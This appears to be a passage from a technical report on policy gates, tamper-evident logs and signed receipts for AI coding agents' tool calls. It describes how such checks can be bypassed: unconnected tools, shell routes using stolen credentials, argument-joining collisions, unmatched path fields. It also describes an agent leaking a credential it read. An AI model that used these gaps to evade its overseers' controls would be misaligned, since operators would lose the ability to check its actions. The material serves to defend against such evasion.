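Saving the record before giving permission matters if the machine crashes. If CATP gave permission first, the agent might change `rates.csv` and the power might fail before the log entry reached the disk, leaving no entry to prompt an investigation. With the record saved first, the same power cut might leave an entry for an edit that never happened. That entry is also misleading, but an investigator can check it against the file.

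Writing the entry isn't enough, because an operating system normally keeps new data in memory for a while before it puts the data on the disk. CATP therefore asks for a flush, which makes the system write the data out, and waits for it to finish:

1. It writes the full action to a temporary file and flushes it.
2. It gives the file its final name and flushes the folder, so that the name survives too.
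3. It adds the decision to the log and flushes the log.
4. It returns the verdict.

If adding the entry fails halfway, CATP cuts the log back to its previous length, so the next entry isn't appended to a partial line. All this adds a short delay to every call.

Logging hooks that run in the background can't block the agent when logging fails. Codex added background hooks in version 0.148.0, and *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends them for audit trails and other work that shouldn't hold up the agent. But Codex silently ignores any verdict these hooks return, so if the disk filled up, the agent would carry on working while the log stopped. That may be fine for usage statistics, but it is a poor choice for a contractor who wants the log to convince a customer.

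Zhou tested these failures in two ways. Zhou first ran 29 cases through CATP's command line, each with an expected exit code. For the check before a tool call, 0 means allow and 2 means block. For the commands that verify logs and receipts or prepare them for an auditor, 0 means success and 1 means rejection.

| Cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed requests and two comparison cases | 5 | 2 for the three malformed requests; 0 for a harmless command and for a malformed request with no policy |
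| An invalid policy and a forbidden command | 2 | 2 for both |
| A read-only folder and a read-only log | 2 | 2 for both, with no new log entry |
| Twenty checks at the same time | 2 | 0 for the intact chain; all twenty entries present |
| Altered or intact logs, receipts and supporting files | 18 | 1 for every alteration except removal of the newest entries; 0 for the rest |

All 29 cases came out as expected, but an expected result isn't necessarily a secure one. For example, CATP was expected to accept a log whose newest entries had been deleted, and it did. Only six of the 29 cases break the check itself while a policy is in place: the three malformed requests, the invalid policy and the two storage faults. Most of the others test what somebody can detect later.

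The second set has 32 tests that run the storage code on a simulated file system in memory. Many make a flush or a rename fail at a chosen moment and check that CATP reports the error or performs the steps in the right order. All 32 passed. Zhou acknowledges that neither set covers killing the process, an operating system crash or a power loss, though flushing is meant to protect against these events. Tests on a simulated file system can show that CATP requests a flush at the right time, but not that a real disk still has the entry after a power loss.

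### Between the decision and the action

Even when the policy check works, the agent may run a different call from the approved one. If the contractor approves an e-mail to the customer but the approval names only the tool `send_email`, the agent could change the recipient afterwards and use the same approval.

The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact arguments. Christian Munoz's Permit profile, an individual Internet-Draft that Zhou compares with CATP, specifies a record that binds a decision to the canonical form of one request. The component that carries out the call then checks the request's hash against the record. If the recipient has changed, the hashes differ and the e-mail isn't sent.

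*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a gate for agents' tool calls, adds further limits on approvals. Each approval belongs to one session, expires at a set time and permits a fixed number of uses. AGATE accepts approvals only from the runtime's own approval event, so it ignores a sentence in a document claiming that the user has agreed. It deducts a use when it allows the call, before the tool runs, so a call that then fails still counts as a use, and the user may have to approve it again. Deducting the use afterward would be worse, because a crash after a payment could leave the approval available for a second payment.

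LeanGuard binds a user's confirmation to the current state of the data as well as to the tool call's arguments. If the order changes after the customer agrees to an exchange, the confirmation no longer matches, and the agent has to ask again.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an action happened. For example, the connection may drop after the runtime sends a 70-euro refund to a payment service but before a reply arrives. Trying again may pay the customer twice, and giving up may leave the customer unpaid. LeanGuard records a reservation before it calls the tool, then adds an outcome of success, failure or unknown. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and still counts against any budget it used. An agent allowed to refund 100 euros in total would have 30 left until somebody determines what happened to the 70. LeanGuard doesn't repeat the refund automatically.

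This prevents double payment, but a refund that never went through may stay blocked until a person asks the payment service. Many services let the caller attach a unique identifier to each request, and they ignore a second request with the same identifier. The runtime can then repeat the refund safely. Ordinary e-mail and most shell commands have no such protection.

### What blocking costs

A check that fails rarely can still stop a long job. Assume that each check wrongly fails with probability 0.001, that the failures are independent, and that any block ends the run. A run of 500 tool calls then finishes with probability

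0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so about four runs in ten stop early for no good reason. To get 99% of the runs through, the check could fail only about once in 50,000 calls.

The rate of 0.001 is an assumption, and a new system may do worse. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on simulated customer-service tasks. Over 7,720 policy decisions, it blocked 1,702 calls, and 72 of those blocks came from faults in the adapter instead of the policy. That is roughly one fault per hundred decisions, though some of the faults may have blocked calls that weren't legitimate. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred 500-call runs would finish if each fault ended the run. In the tests, a blocked call didn't end the run, and the model could try something else.

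The assumption that failures are independent also affects the result. Real failures tend to cluster, because a full disk or an unreachable server affects every call until somebody fixes it. If each outage blocks ten calls in a row and the average failure rate stays at 0.001, an outage begins once in 10,000 calls, and about 95% of the runs have no outage.

Retries help with brief, random faults. Repeating a check is safe because the tool hasn't run yet, but repeating a tool call may not be. If each check gets a second attempt and failures are independent, both attempts fail with probability 0.000001, and 99.95% of runs finish. Retrying doesn't fix a mistyped path or a full disk. The number of attempts also needs a limit, and the system must block the call when attempts run out, because otherwise it would fail open.

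Models also retry calls on their own, often to no purpose. When LeanGuard reported only that a call hadn't run, one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When LeanGuard also gave the broken rule and a hint, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across five models, the share of blocked actions that the agent later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1% with the added detail. Most of these blocks were policy decisions, but the finding also applies when the check itself fails. An agent told that "the check is unavailable" can wait or report the problem, while one told only that the call was denied may repeat it or look for a way around the check.

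Handing the decision to a person avoids ending the run if someone is available, but an overnight job will wait until morning. The person also has to see the tool call's exact arguments, and if the check fails many times a day, they will start approving calls without reading them. The approval needs its own record, or the log will have a gap where someone bypassed the normal check. If the check failed because the log couldn't be saved, the system can't record the approval either, so someone has to repair the storage first.

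Failing closed also gives an attacker a way to stop the agent. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their system is still vulnerable to this, because it blocks whenever evidence is incomplete. Someone who can plant a file that crashes the checker can halt the contractor's job. For a documentation update, a halted job is clearly better than altered rates.

Blocking the call is less clearly right when stopping halfway does damage. Suppose an agent replaces a price list by deleting the old file and then writing the new one. If the log's disk fills up after the deletion, CATP correctly blocks the next call, and the customer's shop has no prices. A blocked call can also leave a database off after an agent has shut it down for maintenance.

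The best protection is to order the steps so that stopping partway is harmless. The agent can write the new price list under a temporary name and then rename it over the old one, as CATP does with its own records. The operator can also check that the policy engine works and that there is enough disk space before the first step that can't be undone. Zhu and Wang's system checks the planned sequence before running any of it, which catches plans that would never have been allowed. It also checks each action again just before running it, so it can still stop in the middle. Recovery needs a new authorization too, so it has to wait if the checker has broken down. An operator therefore needs a way to restore a file or restart a service by hand, without going through the agent or its policy check.

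Another option when the check fails is to block only calls that change something and let seemingly harmless ones, such as file reads, continue. But a file read can lead to a later leak. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that reads a "deployment check" value from a file and copies it into a public internet address record. The value is actually the server's password-like credential. AGATE checks for such leaks by recording what the agent reads and comparing it with what the agent later sends. If the agent read the file while AGATE was down, AGATE would have nothing to compare and might let the credential out even after AGATE recovered.

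## What does a valid receipt prove about the action?

This time, the contractor shows a signed receipt to the customer who found a changed rate. The receipt records that the policy engine allowed an edit to `billing/rates.csv` at 14:02. The signature is valid, but that alone doesn't show whether the rules in force at the time permitted the edit, or even whether the agent made it.

The table lists the claims the customer might want to establish, starting with the easiest. Each needs its own evidence because it can be false even when all the claims above it are true.

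| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's key signed these bytes | A valid signature, and a public key from a trusted source | Somebody else had the key |
| The record stands in this chain | A log extract whose links match | The contractor rebuilt the whole chain |
| The decision followed from this policy | The complete action, the policy and a second run of the rules | The adapter misdescribed the call |
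| The call ran | A record made after the tool returned | The runtime recorded a call it never made |
| The effect occurred | The changed file, or confirmation from the outside service | Something else caused the change |
| The effect was harmless | The judgement of someone who knows what the rates should be | That person is mistaken |

A receipt signed by the contractor's own runtime lets the customer check about the first half of this list. CATP creates its receipts from the log entry it saves before the tool runs, so they can't cover anything that happened afterwards. Zhou therefore claims only that a receipt authenticates a decision about an action, in the form the adapter gave it. A receipt made after the tool returns, like Basu's, also covers the result of the call, though the same runtime wrote it. The customer has to look at the file to find out whether it changed and whether the change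 did any damage.

### Checking a receipt offline

To check a CATP receipt, the customer needs the receipt itself, an export from the log and the contractor's public key. The export contains the log from the first entry of that day up to the entry in question, together with the complete action. The customer then works through these steps, normally with a program:

1. Get the public key from somewhere other than the receipt, such as the signed contract.
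2. Check the receipt's signature with that key.
3. Hash the export and compare the result with the export hash in the receipt. This catches a genuine receipt that someone has paired with a different log.
4. Recompute the links between the exported entries.
5. Find the entry that the receipt refers to, and compare its hash and its contents with the receipt.
6. Hash the complete action and compare the result with the action hash in the entry.
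7. Hash the policy file and compare the result with the policy hash in the entry.

CATP treats the policy comparison as optional, but a customer who skips it learns only that some policy allowed the edit, not what that policy was.

The complete action matters because the log entry shows only a summary, which can leave out the important part. Zhou built two actions with identical 200-character summaries that differed in a field the summary didn't show. Zhou then changed the hidden field in an export, recomputed the export's hash and signed the receipt again. A program that checked only the signature accepted the result, but CATP's verifier rejected it because the action no longer matched the hash in the log. In the contractor's case, a long edit to `rates.csv` might begin with corrected column headings and change a price near the end.

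The export stops at the selected entry, so the customer can't tell from it what the agent did next.

### The policy at the moment of decision

CATP signs receipts on request, perhaps weeks after the decision. Suppose the contractor has added the rule against `billing` in the meantime. If the signing command hashed the current policy file, the receipt would pair an allowed edit with a policy that forbids it, and an honest contractor would look dishonest. A dishonest contractor could also use this flaw to hide a forbidden edit that the policy engine had let through, by deleting the rule and then issuing a receipt with the hash of the milder policy.

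CATP hashes the policy when it makes the decision and saves the hash in the log entry. The receipt command copies that hash instead of computing a new one. When Zhou replaced the policy file after a decision, CATP refused to sign a receipt with the new file, and the verifier rejected the new file as evidence for an existing receipt.

The hash has to come from the same copy of the policy that the engine used. If a program reads the file once to decide and again to compute the hash, someone could save a new version in between, and the log would contain the wrong policy's hash.

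Nobody can turn a hash back into a policy, so the contractor must also keep every old version. If the contractor overwrote the old file, the customer could still rule out any other file as the policy in force, but couldn't find out what the policy allowed. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, a preprint, describe a framework called AgentBound that keeps each version of a policy unchanged and lets an auditor fetch it by its hash. (Another system with the same name enforces permissions on MCP connections.)

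A matching hash identifies the policy the machine used, which may not be the one it should have used. Wang (2026) points out in *ZeroGate*, a preprint on approving an agent's actions in advance, that a locally stored policy hash can match an approval when both are out of date. A customer who kept a copy of the agreed policy could hash it and compare the result with the receipt to see whether the machine was using a different one.

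### Valid signatures on contradictory receipts

A CATP receipt repeats several fields from the log entry, including the decision, the tool and the time, to make the receipt easier to read. Zhou tested what happens when the repeated fields don't match the log entry.

For the test, Zhou generated a temporary key and used it to sign a set of receipts. Most had one deliberate contradiction or a missing or mismatched piece of evidence. Zhou wrote down the expected outcome of each of the 13 cases before running the verifier.

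| What was wrong | Cases | First verifier | Corrected verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Accepts | Accepts |
| The export was missing or belonged to another receipt | 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| A hidden field of the action, or the selected entry | 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| The receipt's phase, policy hash or action hash | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| The receipt's decision, tool, reason, rule or time | 5 | Accepts | Rejects |

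(The phase records whether the entry comes from before or after the tool call.)

The first verifier, in CATP 0.7.5, met 8 of the 13 expectations. It checked that the signature was valid and the log was intact, but it didn't compare those five fields with the log entry. A receipt could therefore read "deny" while its log entry read "allow", and the customer would wrongly conclude that the contractor's policy had blocked the edit. Version 0.7.6 added the missing comparisons and met all 13 expectations on the same receipts and exports.

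The experiment shows that a verifier can perform every cryptographic check correctly and still accept a receipt that contradicts its own evidence. It doesn't show that an outsider can forge a CATP receipt, because the test signer had the key and every signature was genuine.

In practice, the contractor holds the signing key. A contractor determined to deceive the customer would also falsify the log to match the receipt, so the extra comparisons are most useful for catching bugs in the signing program and incomplete falsifications. They also help if the customer already has an honest copy of the log, because the contractor can then no longer change the entry to match the receipt.

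The flaw requires two copies of a field. In Farley's and Sahu's formats, the signed receipt is the link in the chain, so there is no separate log entry that can differ from it. A verifier for a format like CATP's could avoid the flaw by showing the customer the fields from the checked log entry and ignoring the copies in the receipt.

### Two commands with one hash

All these checks start from the adapter's description of the action. Zhou found a case where that description was already incomplete before CATP hashed anything.

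A program on most computers receives its arguments as a list, not as one line of text. Here are two lists for `printf`, a small command that prints text:

```
["printf", "%s", "a b"]      prints: a b
["printf", "%s", "a", "b"]   prints: ab
```

`%s` makes the command print an argument as text. The first list supplies one argument that contains a space, and the second supplies two, which `printf` prints one straight after the other.

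CATP's adapter for Codex joins the items of such a list with spaces. Both lists become `printf %s a b`, so CATP produces the same canonical action and the same hash for both. SHA-256 worked as it should, since it received identical bytes each time and the hash changed when Zhou changed the input text.

No later check can tell whether the original list had one argument or two, because the policy engine, the log and the receipt all contain the same joined text in either case. A stronger signature or a copy of the log held by an outside party would only preserve that text more reliably. Someone who kept the original request could compare it with the receipt, but CATP deliberately leaves the runtime's raw request out of the evidence because it may contain secrets or irrelevant data.

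The loss is trivial with `printf`, but the lists `["rm", "old rates.csv"]` and `["rm", "old", "rates.csv"]` would also become the same text when joined with spaces. The first command deletes one file, `old rates.csv`. The second deletes two, including the current price list, `rates.csv`. A receipt for either command would also be valid for the other.

Zhou used made-up requests for this test and issued no receipts for them. The test doesn't show that current versions of Codex send commands to the adapter in this form, or that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Both versions of CATP had the flaw because it is in the adapter, and better comparisons in the verifier can't fix it.

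Keeping the list intact would preserve the boundaries between arguments, but the rules must then handle lists. CATP's adapter for Claude Code keeps lists intact. In another of Zhou's tests, a rule against the destructive command `rm -rf` blocked it as text but allowed it as a list, because the rule only checked text. Claude Code normally sends shell commands as text, so this gap was also theoretical. An adapter must give different descriptions to any two requests with different effects, and the policy engine needs rules written for those descriptions.

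### Running the decision again

If the receipt passes every check, the customer knows which action and which policy the log entry refers to. But the policy engine may still have applied the policy wrongly. A bug might make it return "allow" for a call that the rules forbid, and CATP would record that verdict with the correct hashes.

The remedy is to run the decision again with a different program. Zhu and Wang built a separate checker that shares no decision code with their authorization system's runtime. The checker starts from the approved task, the initial state and the rules for each operation, then goes through the receipts in order and works out what each decision should have been.

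The checker reproduced all 96 of Zhu and Wang's test cases, which involved 867 receipts. Zhu and Wang also altered records in 2,692 ways, for example by dropping an obligation, widening the resources that the agent could use or changing the order of events. In 1,631 of these, they recomputed the outer hashes so that the chain was intact. The checker rejected every altered record.

In the example of the failed software release, the agent is not allowed to direct customers to an unreviewed version. Someone could edit the log to show both selecting the version and directing customers to it as allowed, then recompute the hashes so that every link matches. The checker would still flag the log, because the rules require the second step to be denied.

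This check catches a false history only if the history breaks the rules. A forger who also invented a review could produce a log that follows the rules, and the checker can examine only the records. Zhu and Wang's receipts have hash links but no public-key signatures, so their design relies on storage that an attacker can't rewrite.

AgentBound is also meant to let outsiders repeat a decision. It applies the strictest of three verdicts, based on the permissions delegated to the agent, the owner's rules and the rules of the website or service involved. In one example from Kaul and colleagues, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. The delegated permissions allow it but the owner's rules call for a review, so the final decision is "review" and a human must approve the launch. The receipt records the version of the owner's rules and identifies the other documents used in the decision.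 An auditor checks the signatures, fetches those documents and evaluates the action again, and should reach the same verdict.

To repeat a policy decision, an auditor needs every fact the original decision used. Kaul and colleagues want rules that depend on changing circumstances, such as the model's confidence, but they say the receipt records the action's invariant fields. Unless the confidence score is also preserved somewhere, nobody can repeat a decision that depended on it. Even a preserved score is only the number the runtime recorded. The policy engine must also give the same verdict every time for the same input, which rules out checks that rely on a language model's judgment. Kaul and colleagues have described a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results.

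Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence that they are correct if the same people wrote both. In *Context Is Not Authority*, a preprint on controls for financial agents, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 616 cases through a reference program and a prototype, which agreed on all of them. They don't present this as a measure of safety, because they wrote the rules and the expected answers together and adapted the prototype's inputs to the same cases. If they had misunderstood what a safe trade requires, both programs could have repeated the mistake.

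Reproducing a decision doesn't show that the policy was good. Under a policy that allows everything, every "allow" is correct and anyone can reproduce it. A more realistic gap is that CATP's path rules don't follow symbolic links, which are file names that point to another file. If `docs/prices.csv` links to `billing/rates.csv`, editing it changes the rates, but a rule against `billing` doesn't match. A second program that applies the rule as written will also return "allow". Zhu and Wang state that their system can't guarantee that the person in charge approved a desirable task, and Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound is only as good as its policies.

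### From permission to effect

A record of permission is little evidence that the call ran, because the runtime might crash or the tool might fail after CATP returns "allow". The customer also needs a record made after the call, but a missing record doesn't show that the call failed. In the one allowed file edit that Zhou tested with Codex, the edit went through, but Codex never sent the event that normally follows a tool call. CATP's log therefore contained the permission but no result.

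Receipts like Basu's, which are signed after the tool returns, are evidence that the call ran. If a model invents a search, it has no real receipt to cite, so checking for the receipt exposes the invention. But an operator who controls the runtime could still sign a receipt for a call that never happened.

An output hash also covers only what the tool returned. An e-mail tool may return "sent" for a message that the recipient's server later rejects. Wang therefore separates the receipt for permission from the evidence of the effect, and notes that the receipt can survive a crash even when the action had no external effect. In a trial on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Wang's system made 4,800 uploads, then retrieved the stored data separately and found that all of it matched the hash of the approved content. Wang ran both the uploads and the checks, so an outsider would want to retrieve the data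 independently.

Reading the result back is easy for a stored file but harder for other actions. For trades, Tang and colleagues compare the price and quantity the broker reports with what the agent was allowed to buy or sell, so the check relies on the broker's report. An outside service that can sign could produce the receipt itself, as *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes.

The customer with the changed rate owns `rates.csv`, so they can check whether the new line matches the text in the complete action. A match would confirm the effect that the contractor describes, but not that the agent caused it. Somebody might have typed the same line by hand after the agent's edit failed. The file's version history would help if it showed when the line changed and under which account.

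Whether the new rate does harm depends on what the customer charges and to whom, which the receipt doesn't record. Timing can also matter. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that looks up a fee correctly but quotes it to a client after the promotional period has ended. A receipt could accurately record the lookup, the permission and the message even though the client was given the wrong price.

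Agents' own reports raise the same problem. If an agent e-mails the customer that the rates are unchanged and cites a file, a receipt can establish what the agent claimed and which passage it cited, but not whether the claim is true. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in the preprint *Actions with Receipts*, using receipts that tie each claim in an agent's answer to an exact passage in a source. They took 16 valid receipts and altered each in ten ways. Nine of the alterations damaged the receipt's structure, for example with a wrong hash or a shifted passage, and the verifier rejected all 144 of those receipts. The tenth substituted a misleading claim that used enough of the passage's words, and the verifier accepted all 16.

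Hu and colleagues expected this because their basic support test checks only whether the passage contains the claim or at least half of its words. They keep that test separate from the integrity checks so that nobody mistakes an intact receipt for a true statement. A stricter test, designed to catch conflicts between claim and passage, did better on 384 claim-passage pairs that people had judged independently, but it still accepted about 7% of the unsupported claims.

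## Which tool calls never reach the adapter?

Every check described so far applies only to calls that the adapter received. If the agent changed the customer's rates without going through the adapter, the policy engine never checked that change against the rules, and the customer has no receipt to examine.

Zhou promises only that CATP evaluates every event that an adapter has translated into the common form, and does so before the runtime carries out the call. This doesn't cover calls that the runtime never reports or events that the adapter can't translate into a form the rules can match.

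Let *E* be everything the agent does to the outside world during a job, and *A* the part of *E* that reached the adapter. A correct policy engine and an unbroken chain support this claim:

for every action *a* in *A*, the engine checked *a* and the log records the decision

The receipts support no claim about actions that bypass the adapter. The hash links join only the records of actions that go through it, so a bypassing action doesn't break a link. If the agent makes 41 changes and 40 of them go through the adapter, the log has 40 entries and every link matches, just as if the agent had made only those 40.

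Tests of AGATE, the gate that compares what an agent reads with what it sends, show that a record can be consistent but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the history of 63 scenarios from stored events on two runtimes, DeepSeek Harness and OpenCode, and the result matched the live version every time. For 53 of the scenarios, they also had a list of the stages they expected to observe. They found events for 334 of 376 stages on DeepSeek Harness and 328 on OpenCode, so more than a tenth of the stages had no event on either runtime. Some of those stages never happened because a policy refused them, but the adapters could not observe others. Zhang and colleagues warn that an action that bypasses the gate may leave neither a record nor a visible gap.

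### Where the gaps are

Suppose the customer keeps the rates in a database as well as in a file. The contractor gives the agent a database tool, connects the tool to the adapter, and writes a rule that lets the agent read the `rates` table but not change it. The agent also has a shell, which it needs to build the documentation.

The simplest gap is a tool that nobody connected to the adapter, perhaps because the contractor added it after setting up the check. Sometimes the runtime offers no way to connect a tool. According to OpenAI, as of May 2026 the Codex hook that runs before a tool call covered file edits, MCP tool calls and simple shell commands. It missed some other shell commands and didn't cover web searches or other kinds of tool. Claude Code's equivalent covers more, running on every tool call in the agent's working loop except `EndConversation`, according to Anthropic. Tools that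 the model's provider runs on its own servers are harder to cover, because the operator's runtime never carries out the call.

The operator's settings can narrow the coverage further. In Codex, a hook that the contractor has set to match only `Bash` doesn't run when the agent calls the database tool. Codex's permission-request hook runs only when Codex is about to ask for approval, so a policy attached there misses every call that doesn't need approval. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a preprint on authorizing agents' actions, describes a check that runs before every tool call. But in the code editor Cursor, the preprint attaches that check to `beforeShellExecution`, which, judging by its name, covers only shell commands.

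Even when a tool is connected to the adapter, the agent can also have a second route to the same service. The contractor's rule about the `rates` table applies to the database tool. If the shell can run a database client and access a password, the agent can make the same change with a shell command. The adapter may well receive that command, but the rule doesn't match because it was written for a different tool. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), a preprint on controlling agents at runtime, therefore treats complete mediation as a necessary condition, and an agent with its own credentials for the service doesn't meet it. Similarly, OpenAI calls its hook a guardrail and not a complete enforcement boundary because Codex can often do equivalent work with another tool.

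AGATE holds back changes to an agent's protected memory files until the operator has reviewed them, but only if the agent makes them with the supported write and edit tools. Changes made through a shell need a separate check.

Other effects begin inside a program that the policy engine has allowed. The adapter receives one shell command, such as `make docs`, and the policy engine returns one verdict. `make` may then start a dozen other programs, which write files and open connections without producing another tool call. The receipt accurately records that the policy engine allowed `make docs`, but not what those programs did.

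Some of these effects arrive late. Zhang and colleagues recorded one about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, with no accompanying event. Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six agent frameworks in the preprint *Stop Means Stop* and found that some tools took effect after the framework had reported a timeout or cancellation. An adapter that writes its final record when the runtime reports the end of a call would record such a call as stopped, even though it took effect later.

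Finally, the adapter may receive a call but be unable to extract the value a rule checks. Suppose the database tool accepts a whole query as a single string, and the contractor's rule checks a field called `table`. The call has no such field, so the rule doesn't match, and the query runs unless the policy denies calls by default.

### The same rules in two runtimes

Zhou tested CATP's adapters for this problem with nine kinds of made-up request, each in a Claude Code version and a Codex version, for a total of 18 cases. In the table, "Rejected" means that the adapter couldn't translate the request, so CATP blocked it without logging it.

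| Request | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless shell command | Allowed | Allowed |
| Destructive command, as text | Blocked | Blocked |
| Destructive command, as a list | Allowed | Blocked |
| File write to a permitted folder | Allowed | Allowed |
| File write to the forbidden folder `secrets` | Blocked | Allowed |
| Three malformed requests | Rejected | Rejected |
| Event name that doesn't fit the phase | Allowed | Rejected |

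All 18 results matched what Zhou had expected from reading the source code. The tests therefore confirm that the adapters work as written, including their gaps.

The write to `secrets` matters most to someone who relies on path rules. Claude Code's file-writing tool puts the path in a field called `file_path`, which CATP's rule compares with the list of forbidden folders. The Codex request instead contains a patch, a block of text describing the whole edit, with no separate field for the path. The rule has nothing to compare, so CATP allows the write. If a contractor moved from Claude Code to Codex with the same policy file, `billing` would no longer be protected, no error message would appear, and the receipts would still contain the correct policy hash.

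A rule that searched the patch's text could find the folder's name, but it would also block a harmless edit to the documentation that mentioned `billing`.

The results for the list differ because only the Codex adapter joins the list's items into text that the rule can match. In the last row, the event's name indicates a different phase, for example after a tool call instead of before it. CATP's Codex adapter compares the name with the phase and rejects a mismatch, while its Claude Code adapter ignores the name.

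Zhou ran eight scripted tests with Claude Code 2.1.159 and Codex 0.155.1 to check whether a real runtime sends such events and obeys a denial, which made-up requests can't show. Each runtime received a shell command and a file write, once under a policy that allowed the action and once under one that denied it. Zhou then checked the disk for the target file, which was absent after all four denials and present after all four permissions. In every case the log's chain was intact and the entry contained the hashes of the policy and the action.

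The real runs also differed from the made-up requests. The version of Codex that Zhou tested edited files through its shell mechanism and reported the edits under the tool name `Bash`, while OpenAI's documentation from May gives the name as `apply_patch`. A rule restricted to `apply_patch` would have missed these edits, so operators need to check which events a runtime actually sends, and check again after an update.

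The adapter may also receive an event before an action but none after it. Codex sent an event after a plain shell command but not after the allowed file edit. If the contractor used the later event to mark calls as complete, that edit would look unfinished.

Eight out of eight is a good result for the two kinds of action tested. The cases don't include web searches, MCP tools or programs that start other programs, and Zhou doesn't claim that the cases show complete mediation.

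### Six ways to attach an adapter

How much an adapter can do with a call depends on where it sits. Zexun Wang's 2026 preprint from the company Ond Holdings, *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, distinguishes six modes and rates each by how well it can intercept an action. The last two columns of the table are inferred from the preprint's short descriptions.

| Mode and rating | Where it attaches | What it can stop | What it can record |
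|---|---|---|---|
| Inline SDK (strong) | In the runtime's own code | Any call that passes through that code | Request, decision, approval and result |
| Lifecycle hook (strong) | At events the runtime sends before and after a call | Calls the runtime announces, if it obeys the verdict | Request and decision, and the result if a later event arrives |
| Session adapter (moderate) | In a local program that receives session and tool events | Some calls | The events it receives |
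| Gateway (moderate) | At an API or protocol boundary | Requests that cross the boundary | Those requests and their responses, but not local actions |
| Bridge (selective) | At a managed platform that forwards events | Only what the platform lets it stop | Whatever the platform forwards |
| Observer (weak) | After execution | Nothing, reliably | Outcomes that somebody reports later |

CATP uses lifecycle hooks, a mode rated strong. The rating measures what an adapter can do with the calls it receives, not how many it receives. An inline SDK around the contractor's database tool could stop every query the tool makes, but it would receive nothing from the shell. A gateway in front of the database is rated only moderate, but it could receive queries from both the tool and the shell.

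The stronger modes can both evaluate a call and block it, while the weaker ones can evaluate a call without being able to block it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), another preprint, uses "mediation" for observing and evaluating an action and "enforcement" for changing or blocking it. AGATE uses the same decision program in all its versions, but its adapter for DeepSeek Harness can veto a call, while the one that Zhang and colleagues tested in OpenCode could only record a finding. A contractor who switched from the first adapter to the second would keep the same rules but could no longer use them to block calls.

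A bridge is also limited because another program keeps the original record. For example, the agent program OpenClaw can use Codex as a component. According to OpenClaw's documentation, Codex then keeps the authoritative record of its own built-in tools, and OpenClaw can copy selected events.

A record from an observer can look much like one from a hook, so Zexun Wang proposes labeling each record to show how enforceable the approval was. The label `pre_execution_gate` means the system could have stopped the action, and `observe_only` means the evidence arrived after the action had run or the agent had given up. A customer who reads "approved" in a receipt needs that label because an approval after the action couldn't have prevented it.

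The preprint also measures how many of the expected receipts arrived for an action:

ρ = |expected stages ∩ observed stages| / |expected stages|

The possible stages are before the input, before the tool runs, after it runs, and before the output. If the system expects all four and receives two, ρ is 0.5. Across 96 test runs on four types of runtime, the reported value was 0.516. Zexun Wang attributes this to a deliberate mix of strong and weak modes, so it isn't an estimate for any one product. The individual scenarios are withheld from the preprint, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

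Even a ρ of 1 wouldn't establish full coverage, because the formula can list expected stages only for actions that have been recorded. If a program started by `make docs` changes the database and no adapter receives an event, the change isn't scored and the average stays the same.

### Closing the other routes

An adapter can't check a call it never receives, so the operator has to block the routes that bypass it. Four measures can do this, and each depends on assumptions that the contractor can test with the database tool and the shell.

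The contractor can start by taking the database password away from the agent. The database tool then sends its queries to a gateway, a separate program that holds the only copy of the password and applies the rules to each query. A shell command that contacts the database directly has no password, so the database refuses the login. This also covers tools that aren't connected to the adapter and programs started by `make`, as long as they need that password to do damage.

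This works only if the agent has no other way to get into the database. The agent must not be able to read another copy of the password in a settings file, an old script or the environment of a running program. It must have no other account on the database, and it must not be able to read the gateway's files or memory. The contractor should also change the password when moving it to the gateway, so that forgotten copies stop working. Even then, the gateway must work out from the text of a query whether it changes `rates`.

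Restricting the network protects the database even if a copy of the password turns up. The contractor lets the shell connect only to the addresses it needs for the documentation, which don't include the database. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points to a precedent in cloud computing, where a proxy beside each service intercepts all of its traffic without changes to the application. This approach is useful for agents because the operator doesn't need a complete list of tools.

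The restriction has to be enforced outside the programs it restricts, because a program can ignore a setting that tells it to use a proxy. Khan's system, SoundGate, requires every action with an outside effect to pass through a gate, and relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to enforce this for network traffic. An action that a developer forgot to connect to the gate then fails because it has no network connection. Khan excludes shared files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine from this protection. This matters if the database runs on the contractor's own laptop, because a connection to it may never use the outside network.

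Operating-system confinement can also cover local routes. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or a connection, and the kernel can apply the same limits to every program started from the shell. The contractor could let `make docs` and everything it starts write to `docs` and a temporary folder, but block access to `billing`, the gateway's files and the database's local connection. These limits also apply to effects that arrive 25 seconds late, as long as the contractor doesn't lift them when the tool call ends.

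Confinement also helps where an adapter can't find a path. Limits on the files themselves still apply when a Codex patch has no path field or a symbolic link gives a file a second name. However, the kernel can't distinguish a database query that reads a rate from one that changes it, because it handles both as bytes sent over the same connection. The contractor therefore still needs the adapter or the gateway for the database tool, which has to run outside the shell's confinement.

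This measure assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaw, that the contractor has written the limits correctly, and that there are few exceptions. Practical deployments do make some exceptions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's staff use Codex in a sandbox, which limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. Certain common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and a second AI agent can approve some other requests to leave it. These exceptions save time, but the operator then depends on the list of commands and the second agent's judgement for whatever happens outside the sandbox.

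The remaining measure moves the check to the service. The policy engine signs a permission for one exact request, much as in Munoz's Permit profile, and the database refuses any query without one. A query from the shell then fails even if it arrives over an open connection with the right password. The contractor has to keep the signing key out of the shell's reach and apply the same check to every means of accessing the database, including the one for administrators. The service must also reject expired or previously used permissions.

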